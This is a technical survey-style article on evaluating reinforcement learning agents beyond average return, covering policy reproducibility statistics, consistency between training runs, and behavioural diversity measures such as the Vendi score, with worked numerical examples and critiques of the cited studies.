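# Evaluating reinforcement learning agents beyond cumulative reward: diversity of behaviour, robustness to opponents and interpretability of strategy

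## Do training runs with the same score behave the same way?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, maps what it observes to its actions. Researchers usually compare agents by their return, the total reward an agent collects in one episode, such as a single game. The average over many episodes estimates the expected return. That average doesn't show whether two agents learned the same behaviour, whether a new opponent could beat them, or whether a person could tell what they are trying to do.

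A training run is one complete training of an algorithm from one random seed, the number that sets the starting point of its random number generator. Two runs of the same algorithm may end with the same average return. Before comparing how their policies behave, it helps to know how much a single policy varies from episode to episode. A robot starts each episode in a slightly different pose, its sensors are noisy and a motor may slip, so the same network with the same weights collects a different return each time. This variation accounts for some of the apparent difference between runs.

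### One policy, replayed many times

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, use the term policy reproducibility for how tightly a policy's returns cluster over repeated episodes. They run the finished policy N times, collect the returns R, and compute the median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}(|R - \text{median}(R)|)$$

Half of the episodes land within one MAD of the median and half land further out. The attraction over the standard deviation is that a few freak episodes barely move it. (The paper sometimes expands the abbreviation as "mean absolute deviation". Its formula takes medians, and the difference turns out to matter.)

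Flageat and colleagues compare policies using the lower confidence bound, which they borrow from Bayesian optimisation. It is the mean return minus α times the spread, for an α the user picks. At α = 0 it equals the expected return, and a larger α penalises erratic policies more. Because α is used only after training, anyone can recompute the ranking with a different α.

The experiments compared four algorithms on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, with noise added to the actions, the starting state, the observations, the policy's parameters or the reward. SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms, learn a value estimate from the reward at each time step. Evolution strategies (ES) instead perturb the network's weights and move them towards perturbations that raise the return of the whole episode. R-ES is ES with a penalty on the spread of returns. Each algorithm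 had 10 seeds, and each final policy ran for 256 episodes.

On Ant with noisy actions, SAC had the highest mean return, 6,752, with a MAD of 119, while ES averaged 4,349 with a MAD of 0.87. With a noisy starting state, the MADs were much closer. SAC averaged 7,269 with a MAD of 1.70, and R-ES averaged 5,156 with a MAD of 0.11. Setting α to 2,000 puts R-ES ahead of SAC, at 4,865 to 3,646, but that α means giving up 2,000 points of return to lower the MAD by one point, which few users would knowingly accept.

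On HalfCheetah, however, plain ES had a higher MAD than TD3 under four of the five kinds of noise, and under parameter noise it had the highest MAD of all four algorithms (200, against 126 for SAC). So the finding that evolution strategies give more reproducible policies holds well on Ant but only inconsistently on HalfCheetah.

### The breakfast robot as a test of the measure

The paper opens with the example of a robot that cooks breakfast. Policy A makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, about one morning a week. Policy B makes a decent breakfast every day. Both have the same expected return, but most people would prefer B.

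A useful test of the proposed measure is an example where A scores 100 in 85% of episodes and 0 in the rest, while B always scores 85.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 85 |
| Median | 100 | 85 |
| MAD | 0 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 35.7 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 15% | 0 | 85 |

A's median is 100, and 85% of its episodes score exactly that, so the median deviation is zero. The interquartile range, which Flageat and colleagues suggest as an alternative that better indicates the worst cases, is also zero, because the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 100. With either measure, the lower confidence bound is therefore 85 for both policies at every α. If the median replaces the mean, as the paper advises when episodes are few, the robot that burns the eggs gets the higher bound, 100 compared with 85.

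The MAD is designed to be insensitive to outliers, so it does not reflect the rare failures that matter here. With two possible outcomes, it stays at zero until half of all episodes fail, and the interquartile range stays at zero until a quarter do. A true mean absolute deviation, taken around the mean, would have been 25.5 for A.

Something similar seems to have happened in the real data. The appendix to the 2023 preprint of *Beyond Expected Return* gives lower confidence bounds computed with other measures of spread, and those spreads can be calculated from the bounds. For SAC on Ant with a noisy starting state, the MAD is 1.70, but the interquartile range is roughly 90 and the standard deviation roughly 770. Most episodes were nearly identical and a minority went very differently. With the standard deviation and α = 2, SAC keeps its lead over R-ES, by 5,722 to 5,115. The weights differ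 as well as the measures, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable, but the preprint's remark that the trends are the same whichever measure one picks overstates the agreement in this case. The remark does hold for noisy actions, where R-ES leads under both measures.

The last row of the table is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed using CVaR and the interquartile range both across replays of a fixed policy and across training runs. They found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to policies that defend computer networks, where the worst cases are what an operator cares about.

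The fraction used for CVaR is hard to choose. If A failed in 5% of episodes instead of 15%, its average over the worst 15% would be 67, since two-thirds of that tail would be perfect breakfasts. A smaller fraction isolates the failures but leaves fewer episodes to average. Out of 256 episodes, the worst 15% is 38 and the worst 1% is two or three. No statistic can reveal a failure that never occurs in the test. A failure with a 1% chance per episode has about an 8% chance of not occurring in 256 episodes, and about an 82% chance of not occurring in 20.

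### When the return repeats and the behaviour does not

A single policy can also earn the same return in different ways. Flageat and colleagues imagine the breakfast robot fetching ingredients along a different path each morning in the same kitchen. The food arrives either way, but a person used to one path may walk into the robot when it takes another.

The behavioural MAD measures how much behaviour varies. Each episode is described by the share of time each foot touches the ground, and the behavioural MAD is the MAD of the distances between every pair of episodes. On Ant, the ranking resembled the one for returns, and R-ES did well although its training penalised only the spread of returns. On HalfCheetah, ES was much less consistent.

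The results also depend on how behaviour is described. Both evolution strategies lost some of their advantage when the description was the full sequence of states in an episode instead of foot contact. The full sequence is a poor description for walking robots, since two identical gaits half a step out of phase would count as far apart.

The behavioural MAD has the same weakness as the ordinary MAD. If a robot uses one gait in 85% of episodes and a second gait in the rest, about three-quarters of all pairs contain two episodes with the same gait, so the median distance and the behavioural MAD are both zero. A robot that used three equally different gaits equally often would also get zero, because two-thirds of its distances would share one value. The average distance between episodes would be above zero in both cases and is probably the safer statistic.

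### From episodes to runs

*Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) shows how easily variation between plays of one policy gets confused with variation between training runs. The study trained three algorithms on five Atari games, with 10 seeds for each pairing, and had every trained policy play its game 100 times. For A2C on Q\*bert, the scores of a single policy had two peaks, and the mean of 2,425 fell between them, among the scores the policy was least likely to get. On Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when scores were pooled across seeds. A mean with a standard error would look much the same in both cases, even though a very different score may come from replaying the same policy on Q\*bert but from retraining on Space Invaders.

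Clary and colleagues recommended publishing the whole distribution of scores for several seeds. They pointed out that running a trained policy for another hundred games takes far less computation than training a new one. Their evidence covers only scores, and two runs with identical score distributions could still play differently.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the policies directly. Take two independent runs of an algorithm 𝒜, giving policies π₁ and π₂. In a state s, each policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and a divergence D measures how far apart those two distributions are. Average this over states, then over pairs of runs:

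$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1,\pi_2 \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\left[D(\pi_1(\cdot|s), \pi_2(\cdot|s))\right]\right]$$

The paper calls this quantity behavioural consistency, although a lower value means more consistent runs. The distribution μ covers the states that the algorithm's own policies visit, averaged over runs. This is sensible, since disagreement about a state that no policy reaches doesn't affect what the robot does. But it also means that two algorithms are tested on different states, so a lower value for one shows only that its runs agree more on the states its own policies visit.

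D is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows when one policy assigns high probability to actions that are unlikely under the other.

### Why a higher temperature pulls runs together

Much of the disagreement between runs starts in the critic, the network that estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the action with the highest estimate, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the actions.

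Suppose a state has two actions. One run's critic values them at 10 and 9, and the other's values them at 9 and 10. These estimates are close, but at a temperature of 0.1 each policy chooses the action its critic values more highly over 99.99% of the time, and the KL divergence between the policies is about 10. At a temperature of 1, each policy chooses that action 73% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.46. At a temperature of 10, both policies choose the two actions almost equally often, and the divergence is about 0.005.

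In general, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most 2Δ/T, where Δ is the largest gap between the two critics on any action in the state and T is the temperature. The logarithm of π₁(a)/π₂(a) is the gap on action a divided by T, plus a term from the normalising constants. Neither part can exceed Δ/T, so their sum is at most 2Δ/T. Setting T to Δ/κ, for a chosen tolerance κ, therefore keeps the divergence to at most 2κ, however wrong either critic is.

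Keeping the temperature high throughout training would make the runs agree, but only by making their policies nearly random, as at a temperature of 10 in the two-action example. Hussing and colleagues instead set the temperature according to how much the critics disagree, so that it can fall as the critics converge. They prove that in an idealised setting, where two runs share a temperature and make exact updates, the gap between the critics shrinks geometrically and both critics end near the best achievable values.

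In practice, a training run has no access to another run's critic. Many algorithms already train two critics to curb overestimation, and the paper's method, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), uses the gap between them to estimate the gap between separate runs. In each state, QED samples eight actions from the current policy, takes the absolute difference between the two critics' values for each action, and summarises the eight differences with an expectile, a kind of average tilted towards the larger values. It then divides the result by the number of action dimensions and by a setting k to get the temperature, which it keeps between a minimum and a maximum. A smaller k means a stronger push towards agreement.

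The proof does not fully apply to QED in practice. It requires the largest gap between runs over all actions, but QED uses a summary over eight actions of the gap between two critics, which learned from the same data and may share the same errors. The ceiling on the temperature can also keep it below what the bound requires. Support for using the gap between critics as a substitute comes from a correlation across 18 tasks, where the early gap between the two critics tracked the gap between seeds with an R² of 0.77. This shows which tasks produce divergent critics, but it is weaker evidence that the method finds the right states within a task.

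### What QED achieved, and at what cost

Hussing and colleagues tested QED on 18 simulated control tasks with 10 seeds each, on top of two base algorithms. SAC-LN is SAC with a normalisation step that keeps the critic from diverging. MAD-SAC also trains its critic on data from a learned model of the environment, which helps the critic estimate the value of actions the agent has rarely tried.

The divergence between runs fell by a factor of about 100 for both MAD-SAC and SAC-LN, and with a well-chosen k the return did not fall. At the strongest setting, learning was slower, and MAD-SAC lost roughly 5% of its return and SAC-LN more than 10%. Fixing a high temperature instead gave a mean return about 7% below QED's at the lowest divergence measured.

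QED makes training runs behave more alike, but the hundredfold drop in KL divergence does not mean a hundredfold convergence in movement. For two bell-shaped action distributions of equal width, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. Making both distributions ten times wider therefore cuts the divergence a hundredfold, even if their centres do not move. QED raises the temperature, which widens the distributions, so this alone could explain part of the drop. Hussing and colleagues checked by measuring the distance between the actions of different runs over 100-step rollouts, and that distance also fell substantially. In one running task, three ordinary runs began with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop, while all three QED runs began with the same wide jump.

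More consistent behaviour did not always bring more consistent scores. The spread of returns shrank by up to half for MAD-SAC but not for SAC-LN, because some SAC-LN runs became unstable at the higher temperature and failed to learn. The effect on returns therefore seems to depend on how well the base algorithm tolerates the extra randomness. On tasks with many action dimensions, the divergence between policies often stayed above 1, the level the paper regards as important for similar behaviour over many steps.

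In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard. They call an algorithm replicable if two runs with the same internal random seed but fresh data from the environment return the identical policy with high probability. The main technique is to round both runs' estimates to the same randomly placed grid, so that two estimates that are close enough usually land on the same point. The guarantees cover problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, which leaves out most deep reinforcement learning. QED addresses a different question, because it compares runs with different seeds.

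### Language models, and the trouble with three seeds

The same issue arises in language models trained with reinforcement learning, where each run is expensive and researchers often have very few. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One reward was given for correct decisions. The other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. To test for dependence, they either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler, and measured how much more often the filler changed the decision than the cut did. A larger gap means the content of the reasoning mattered more.

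Over three seeds, the accuracy reward gave gaps of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the reward with the bonus gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The two averages differ by about 0.06, while the seeds of the accuracy reward alone span 0.18. Someone who had trained only the second seed of each would have concluded that the bonus works, and someone who had trained only the third that it backfires. Statistical tests over the test items would not have revealed the problem, because all six runs were individually significant, including accuracy runs with opposite signs. Mendi and Bent conclude that the unit to count is the training run, not the test item.

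Three seeds per reward is very few. Even if all three runs with the bonus had beaten all three without it, an exact two-sided permutation test would give p = 0.1, because there are only 20 ways to split six runs into two groups of three. The large spread also comes almost entirely from the runs without the bonus, since those with it stayed within 0.05 of each other. The result is a good reason to distrust comparisons based on single runs, but it does not show that the two rewards have the same effect.

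In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small language model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 0.34 to 0.49 across runs, while the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 0.26 to 0.90. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate.

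Training runs can differ even when they share a seed. Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer split each batch of training data, which affects nothing except the rounding of floating-point sums. Across six such configurations, the admission rate ranged from 0.19 to 0.85. Repeating one configuration five times produced bit-for-bit identical models. In each of eight other tests, they saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times with different random sampling. The final admission rates ranged from 0.11 to 0.88 in the most extreme test, but the typical spread was much narrower.

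The proposed explanation is that training lets behaviour vary where the reward does not constrain it, and a control experiment supports this. A polite stock phrase with no rule for its use appeared in 0 to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When the training examples tied the same phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

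Feng and colleagues also found a partial remedy. It resembles QED, which pulls every run towards the uniform policy, but it penalises drift from the model's starting policy instead, and only on failed attempts. Pulling runs towards any shared policy makes them more alike, and the choice of policy determines which behaviour they share. With the penalty, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.19 to 0.09, but the model solved fewer puzzles. In a larger model from the same family, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.09 and the model solved slightly more puzzles.

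Runs do not always differ this much. Smaller tests by Feng and colleagues on the Gemma and Phi model families did not show the large spread. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that, in models trained to write code, the rates of different kinds of failure varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of about one to three percentage points, and that the difference between training conditions held at two model sizes. The study used three seeds per condition, enough to detect a swing like the one in admission rates but not to rule out an occasional unusual run.

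### Is variation between runs a fault or a resource?

For anyone who retrains an agent, variation between runs is mostly a drawback. A developer who adjusts the reward, trains again and sees new behaviour cannot tell whether the adjustment or chance caused it. A safety check on one run is weak evidence about the next if the rate at which agents admit failure can range from a quarter to nine-tenths under the same training setup.

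Consistency has to be reported alongside return. Hussing and colleagues note that an algorithm that always outputs the same constant policy would be perfectly consistent but useless. Something close to this happened on Ant with noisy parameters, where R-ES had a MAD of 0.00 but an average return of 6, compared with thousands under the other kinds of noise.

Variation between runs also gives a developer a choice. If twenty runs solve puzzles about equally well, the developer can keep one that reports its failures. The chosen run then needs a fresh test because, as Clary and colleagues warn, the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. Many tasks also have several good solutions, and Hussing and colleagues leave open when an algorithm should preserve that variety. Preserving it deliberately requires a measure of diversity across a whole set of policies, and the average divergence between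 pairs is only a crude one.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks from different seeds to imitate one expert, then used formal verification to select those that behaved identically in every state they could reach. The selected networks still relied on different features of the state, and an ensemble of them could be more robust than a single member when the environment changed. These policies learned by imitation rather than by reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over directly. It does show a limit of any divergence measure that averages over visited states, because two runs can have zero divergence on those states and still act differently in a state that neither has visited.

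## How can the diversity of behaviour be measured?

The average divergence between pairs of runs measures how far apart the policies are, but not how many different behaviours the set contains. Ten policies that form two groups of five similar policies can have the same average as ten policies that each differ a little from all the others. A measure of behavioural diversity therefore has to describe the whole set. To define one, the evaluator chooses what to compare, such as actions, visited states, whole trajectories or outcomes, and how to compute the similarity between two of them.

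Both choices matter even in a tiny grid world. Suppose a wall stands between the start and the goal, and an agent can walk round it on the left or the right in the same number of steps. We record three episodes, two identical ones that go left and one that goes right. All three are the same if we compare outcomes, because each ends at the goal. If we compare the squares visited, there are two kinds of episode, and how different they are depends on the similarity function.

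### Actions, trajectories and visited states

The cheapest measure is policy entropy, which many algorithms compute during training anyway:

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$$

A policy's entropy in state s is zero when it always takes the same action there, and highest when all actions are equally likely. But random actions don't necessarily produce varied behaviour. Suppose an agent can take either of two routes, each ten steps long. An agent that tosses a coin at the first step and then follows its chosen route exactly will use both routes equally, yet its entropy averages only 0.07, since it is log 2 at the first step and zero at the other nine. An agent that always goes left, but chooses at random at every step between two moves with the same effect, averages 0.69. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues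 that entropy bonuses, which reward randomness during training, often produce local variation without producing different trajectories.

Computing the entropy over routes instead of actions avoids this problem. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with two routes round a wall, the left one slightly shorter. An agent trained only to maximise reward took the left route in 95% of its successful episodes, while an agent trained to keep both routes split its successful episodes 55 to 45 between them. Their route entropies, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.29 and 0.99. When the experimenters blocked the left route, only the second agent reached the target. Route entropy is a very clear measure of diversity, but it requires a list of the possible routes, which few tasks provide.

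Without a list, an evaluator can turn each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ), called an embedding, and average the distances between all pairs:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert\varphi(\tau_i)-\varphi(\tau_j)\rVert$$

Flageat and colleagues used an embedding of this kind, the share of time each foot of a walking robot touches the ground. The average distance between episodes is easy to compute, but it can be higher when behaviour clusters at the extremes than when it is more varied. If half of many episodes in a hall ten metres wide follow one wall and half follow the other, two episodes picked at random are 5 metres apart on average. If the episodes instead divide evenly among five routes spaced 2.5 metres apart, the average falls to 4 metres, even though there are more routes.

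Capping every distance at 1 creates a different problem, because the average distance barely rises when a new behaviour joins many others. With m equally common and completely different behaviours, the average distance between two random episodes is 1 − 1/m. It rises from 0.50 to 0.67 when a third behaviour joins two others, but only from 0.950 to 0.952 when a twenty-first joins twenty. Friedman and Dieng point out this loss of sensitivity in *The Vendi Score* (2022) and propose a measure that equals m in this case, so it rises by 1 with each new behaviour.

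Occupancy measures offer a more principled description of behaviour than a hand-made embedding. Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, define the occupancy of a state s and action a as the expected share of an episode's N steps that the policy π spends taking a in s:

$$x_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\right]$$

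*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a discounted occupancy over states alone, which gives more weight to early states. A policy's average reward per step is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's occupancy multiplied by its reward. Two policies can have the same average reward while visiting almost entirely different states.

A simple distance between two occupancy measures is half the sum of their absolute differences, which ranges from 0 for identical measures to 1 for measures that don't overlap. If each route in the grid world visits ten squares, and the two routes share only the start and the goal, their distance by visited squares is 0.8. For policies that depend only on the current state, the occupancy measure determines the policy in every state the policy can reach, so in principle it captures all observable behaviour. In practice,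 Feiden and Garcke divide the space of states and actions into bins and count visits over a single episode, so the result depends on the bins.

### Filling a grid of behaviours

Quality-diversity search is a family of evolutionary algorithms that look for many good solutions instead of one. The best-known, MAP-Elites, describes each policy by a few numbers, such as a robot's final position, and divides the space of possible descriptions into cells called niches. Each niche keeps only the best policy found for it so far, and the algorithm makes new candidates by altering copies of the stored ones. The usual scores for such a collection are coverage, which is the share of niches that hold a policy, and the QD-score:

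$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{filled niches}} (f_i + c)$$

Here fᵢ is the return of the policy in niche i, and c is a constant that keeps every filled niche's contribution positive.

The QD-score can be hard to interpret because it combines quality and variety in one number. If one search fills 80 of 100 niches with policies that average 50 points, and another fills 50 niches with policies that average 80, both score 4,000 with c = 0. Raising c to 10 puts the first search ahead, by 4,800 to 4,500, because the constant is added for each filled niche regardless of how well its policy performs. Reporting coverage and average return separately would show the difference between the searches.

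Neither score can be compared across different sets of niches. Feiden and Garcke were comparing several ways of describing behaviour, so they judged each search only by the best policy it found. Their four tasks used a two-legged walker, a point moving through a maze, and a four-legged robot facing either a trap or a maze. The occupancy description was competitive with task-specific descriptions on all four. It beat the best established general-purpose description on one task and matched it on the other three. This is good evidence that occupancy helps a search escape dead ends, but it doesn't show how varied the resulting collections were.

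The choice of description can determine the result. In mazes, designers usually describe a policy by its final position. In the two-route grid, this would put every successful policy in the same niche, since they all end at the goal, and MAP-Elites would discard one route. Adding more numbers to the description helps until there are too many niches. With ten divisions per number, two numbers give 100 niches and six give a million.

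Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the grid by training a small population on a continuous score:

$$S = \sum_{n} f_n - \sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

The score adds up each policy's quality f and subtracts a penalty for the overlap between each pair. The penalty shrinks as the pair's behaviour descriptions b move apart, at a rate set by ℓ. Two policies of quality 1 score 2 if they are far apart and 1 if they are identical, so the duplicate adds nothing. But a third identical copy lowers the total to 0, because the formula now subtracts three overlaps. The score is a lower bound on coverage that works as a training signal but not as a count of behaviours.

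The formula needed adjustment even as a training signal. When a policy had many close neighbours, the formula could favour getting worse at the task, because a weaker policy incurs a smaller overlap penalty. Hedayatian and colleagues found that this destabilised training, so they gave the task reward a fixed weight instead. On Atari games played from screen images, the adjusted method matched the quality of PPO, a standard algorithm, and produced substantially more diversity.

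### The Vendi score

Ecologists can measure diversity by the effective number of species, which accounts for some species being common and others rare. It is the exponential of the entropy calculated from each species' share of the population. Four equally common species have an effective number of 4. If one species makes up 97% of the animals and three others 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2.

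This calculation requires someone to sort the animals into species first. The Vendi score replaces the sorting with a similarity function k, which compares two trajectories and gives 1 when they are the same. For n trajectories, the similarities form an n × n matrix K with ones down its diagonal. The function must be of a kind, called positive semidefinite, that never produces negative eigenvalues. Dividing K by n makes the diagonal add up to 1, and the eigenvalues λ of a matrix always add up to the same total as its diagonal. The result is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, just like a list of shares, so the same formula applies:

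$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

When trajectories have similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the non-zero eigenvalues of K/n are the groups' shares of the set. K then consists of square blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. A block of n₁ trajectories has a single non-zero eigenvalue, n₁, and dividing it by n gives that group's share. The Vendi score therefore equals the ecologists' effective number in this case, but it also works when similarities lie between 0 and 1.

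For the three episodes in the grid world, let s be the similarity between the left and right routes:

$$\frac{K}{3} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1 & s\\ 1 & 1 & s\\ s & s & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = 0,\ \frac{3\pm\sqrt{1+8s^2}}{6}$$

One eigenvalue is always zero, because the second left-hand episode adds nothing to the first. The other two depend on s.

| Similarity of the two routes | Other eigenvalues | Vendi score |
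|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 and 0.333 | 1.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.691 and 0.309 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.789 and 0.211 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |

A similarity of 0 treats the routes as entirely different, 0.2 is the share of squares they have in common, and 1 is the result of comparing their outcomes. The agent's behaviour is the same in every row. A Vendi score therefore means little without its similarity function, also called a kernel, and scores computed with different kernels are not comparable.

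Some training methods use the determinant of the similarity matrix instead, which is the product of its eigenvalues. One exact duplicate makes the determinant zero, so left, left, right would score the same as left, left, left. Adding a small constant ε to the diagonal avoids the zero, but *DiscoDemo* (2026), a study of robot demonstrations, points out that if there are near-duplicates, ε and the number of near-duplicates then determine the result. The study therefore uses the Vendi score to evaluate diversity, but says the determinant is suitable for selecting a varied subset.

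*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) shows that the standard Vendi score can count two very rare classes as one, and generalises the score to a family with a parameter q, called the order. Lower orders give rare behaviours more weight. The standard score has order 1. The order 2 score is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which gives 1.8 for the top row of the table.

The Vendi score can even fall when behaviours become less alike. For example, if the first of three trajectories has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the other two, and those two have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, the score is 2.03. If the similarity between those two drops to 0, the score falls to 1.93. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three properties that a diversity measure should have. Monotonicity rules out reversals like this one, uniqueness concerns duplicates, and continuity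 means that small changes in the items cause only small changes in the score. None of the existing measures they reviewed has all three properties, but they construct two examples that do. It is best not to treat small differences in Vendi score as evidence that one agent's behaviour is more varied than another's.

### When the order of states matters

A diversity score based on occupancy measures can miss differences in the order of behaviour. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might start in the hall, clean the kitchen, return to the hall, clean the bedroom and return again. The next day it cleans the bedroom first, a difference that anyone waiting to use the kitchen would notice. If the state records only the robot's position, both trajectories contain the same states and actions in the same numbers. Their occupancy measures are therefore identical, and a Vendi score based on them is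 1.

*Beyond Reward Maximization*, a 2026 workshop paper, introduces the Temporal Vendi Score (TVS) for such cases. TVS keeps the entropy of the eigenvalues but compares trajectories in a way that accounts for the sequence of states and the temporal structure of the environment. In simple environments where the experimenters controlled the number of solutions, TVS ranked diversity more robustly and meaningfully than the standard baselines. A further test used a high-dimensional continuous environment, where the true number of solutions is usually unknown. Such a test can show that the score is practical to compute, but the evidence for its accuracy comes mainly from the simple environments.

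A measure that is too sensitive to order can also count two identical gaits as different because they are half a step out of phase. An order-sensitive kernel has to distinguish a delay from a real change of plan, and whether a delay matters depends on the task.

### Saying which diversity is meant

No single kernel suits every purpose, so *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) lets the user supply the similarity function. It uses the resulting Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct skills, both to evaluate sets of skills and to train them. A skill here is a policy that pursues one of several goals.

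In one demonstration, an agent had eight skills, each represented by five trajectories, and the kernel measured how much two skills overlapped in the space of observations. Eight untrained, random skills scored 2.6. After training with an established method that rewards skills for being easy to tell apart, the score was 7.6, close to the maximum of 8. The score for random skills is a useful baseline because it measures the apparent variety before any learning.

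Lintunen then trained sets of eight skills on three kernels in a simple two-dimensional world with no task reward. The first kernel compared the directions of the skills' average positions and spread the skills out at different angles. The second used the distance between those averages and pushed the skills away from each other. The third compared how much area each skill covered and produced a mixture of compact and wide-ranging skills. Eight skills that fan out in eight directions but cover equal areas would score near the maximum on the first kernel and 1 on the third. These experiments are a proof of concept and don't show which kinds of diversity help with a real task.

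Diversity can also be measured by comparing playstyles. Two racing drivers may follow the same line round a track while one brakes early and the other late, and a map of where they went would hardly distinguish them. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) sorts observations into a limited number of discrete states and compares what two players do in the same state. This separates how a player responds to a situation from which situations the player gets into. The comparison resembles the divergence between runs, but it needs only recorded play, so it also works for people.

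Lin tests such measures by using them to identify the player behind a sample of play, in games that include racing simulators, the puzzle game 2048 and Go, where there were 200 players to choose from. Playstyle measures can therefore be checked against a correct answer, unlike most diversity scores. A similarity measure that passes this test can then be used to count distinct trajectories, as Lin does for Atari games. How finely to divide play into discrete states remains a compromise. If the states are too fine, two players rarely reach the same one, which leaves little to compare. Coarse states can merge situations that call for different actions, so that a difference in circumstances looks like a difference in style.

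### Noise, sample size and quality

Random variation can raise a diversity score without adding any behaviour a person would recognise. Suppose an agent walks the left-hand route 20 times, with small sidesteps that give every pair of walks a similarity of 0.9. The matrix has one large eigenvalue of 0.905 and 19 small ones of 0.005 each. Together, the small ones raise the Vendi score to 1.81, almost as high as for the three clean episodes on two routes. With 100 such walks, the score is 2.18. The order-2 score is much less affected, at 1.22 for 20 walks and 1.23 for 100, but it also gives less weight to rare but genuine behaviours. One practical check is to replay a single policy known to use one route, compute its score on the same number of episodes, and measure how far the tested agent's score exceeds it.

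Sample size affects the score even without noise. An agent that takes each of two routes half the time has a true score of 2 if the routes have nothing in common. In a sample of three episodes, all take the same route a quarter of the time, so the expected score is only 1.67. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows. On three large collections of images, the score was still rising at 20,000 samples, about the most for which it is feasible to calculate exactly. The score may level off much sooner for robot trajectories, but two agents should still be compared on equal numbers of episodes. *DiscoDemo* does this by collecting 24 successful episodes from each source, all starting from the same scene, and averaging the score over 200 random subsets of 20.

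Bootstrapping, the usual way to put an error bar on a statistic, lowers a diversity score because it samples with replacement, which creates duplicates. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of 73 websites that people built with AI tools, therefore draws smaller subsets without replacement. The order-2 score was 12.0 when the study compared whole pages and 16.3 when it compared only the top of each page. The second score falls outside the range of sampling uncertainty for whole pages, which was 9.1 to 15.0 on the wider of two estimates.

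Two measures of diversity can also agree because they are calculated from the same data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that either is accurate. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports both a Vendi score and an average pairwise distance for language models, but notes that they are expected to agree because they use the same similarity matrix. A measure based on a different description of behaviour would be a better check.

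An agent may also get a high diversity score by failing in many different ways. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a diversity bonus by reaching for several wrong locations. They therefore look for variety only among successful trajectories. On a set of simulated manipulation tasks, their method found several reliable strategies where standard reinforcement learning found one. However, a measure restricted to successes ignores how often the agent succeeds, so an agent that succeeds in 2% of episodes by five different routes would outscore one that always succeeds but uses only two routes. The success rate therefore has to appear next to the diversity score. Multiplying the two, as some quality-weighted scores do, brings back the ambiguity of the QD-score.

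### Does training narrow what a language model can do?

Loss of diversity has become one of the main disputes about what reinforcement learning does to language models. The training rewards a model whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer, for instance to a maths problem. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a model that gives only correct answers receives the maximum reward, whether it always uses one solution or spreads its answers over fifty.

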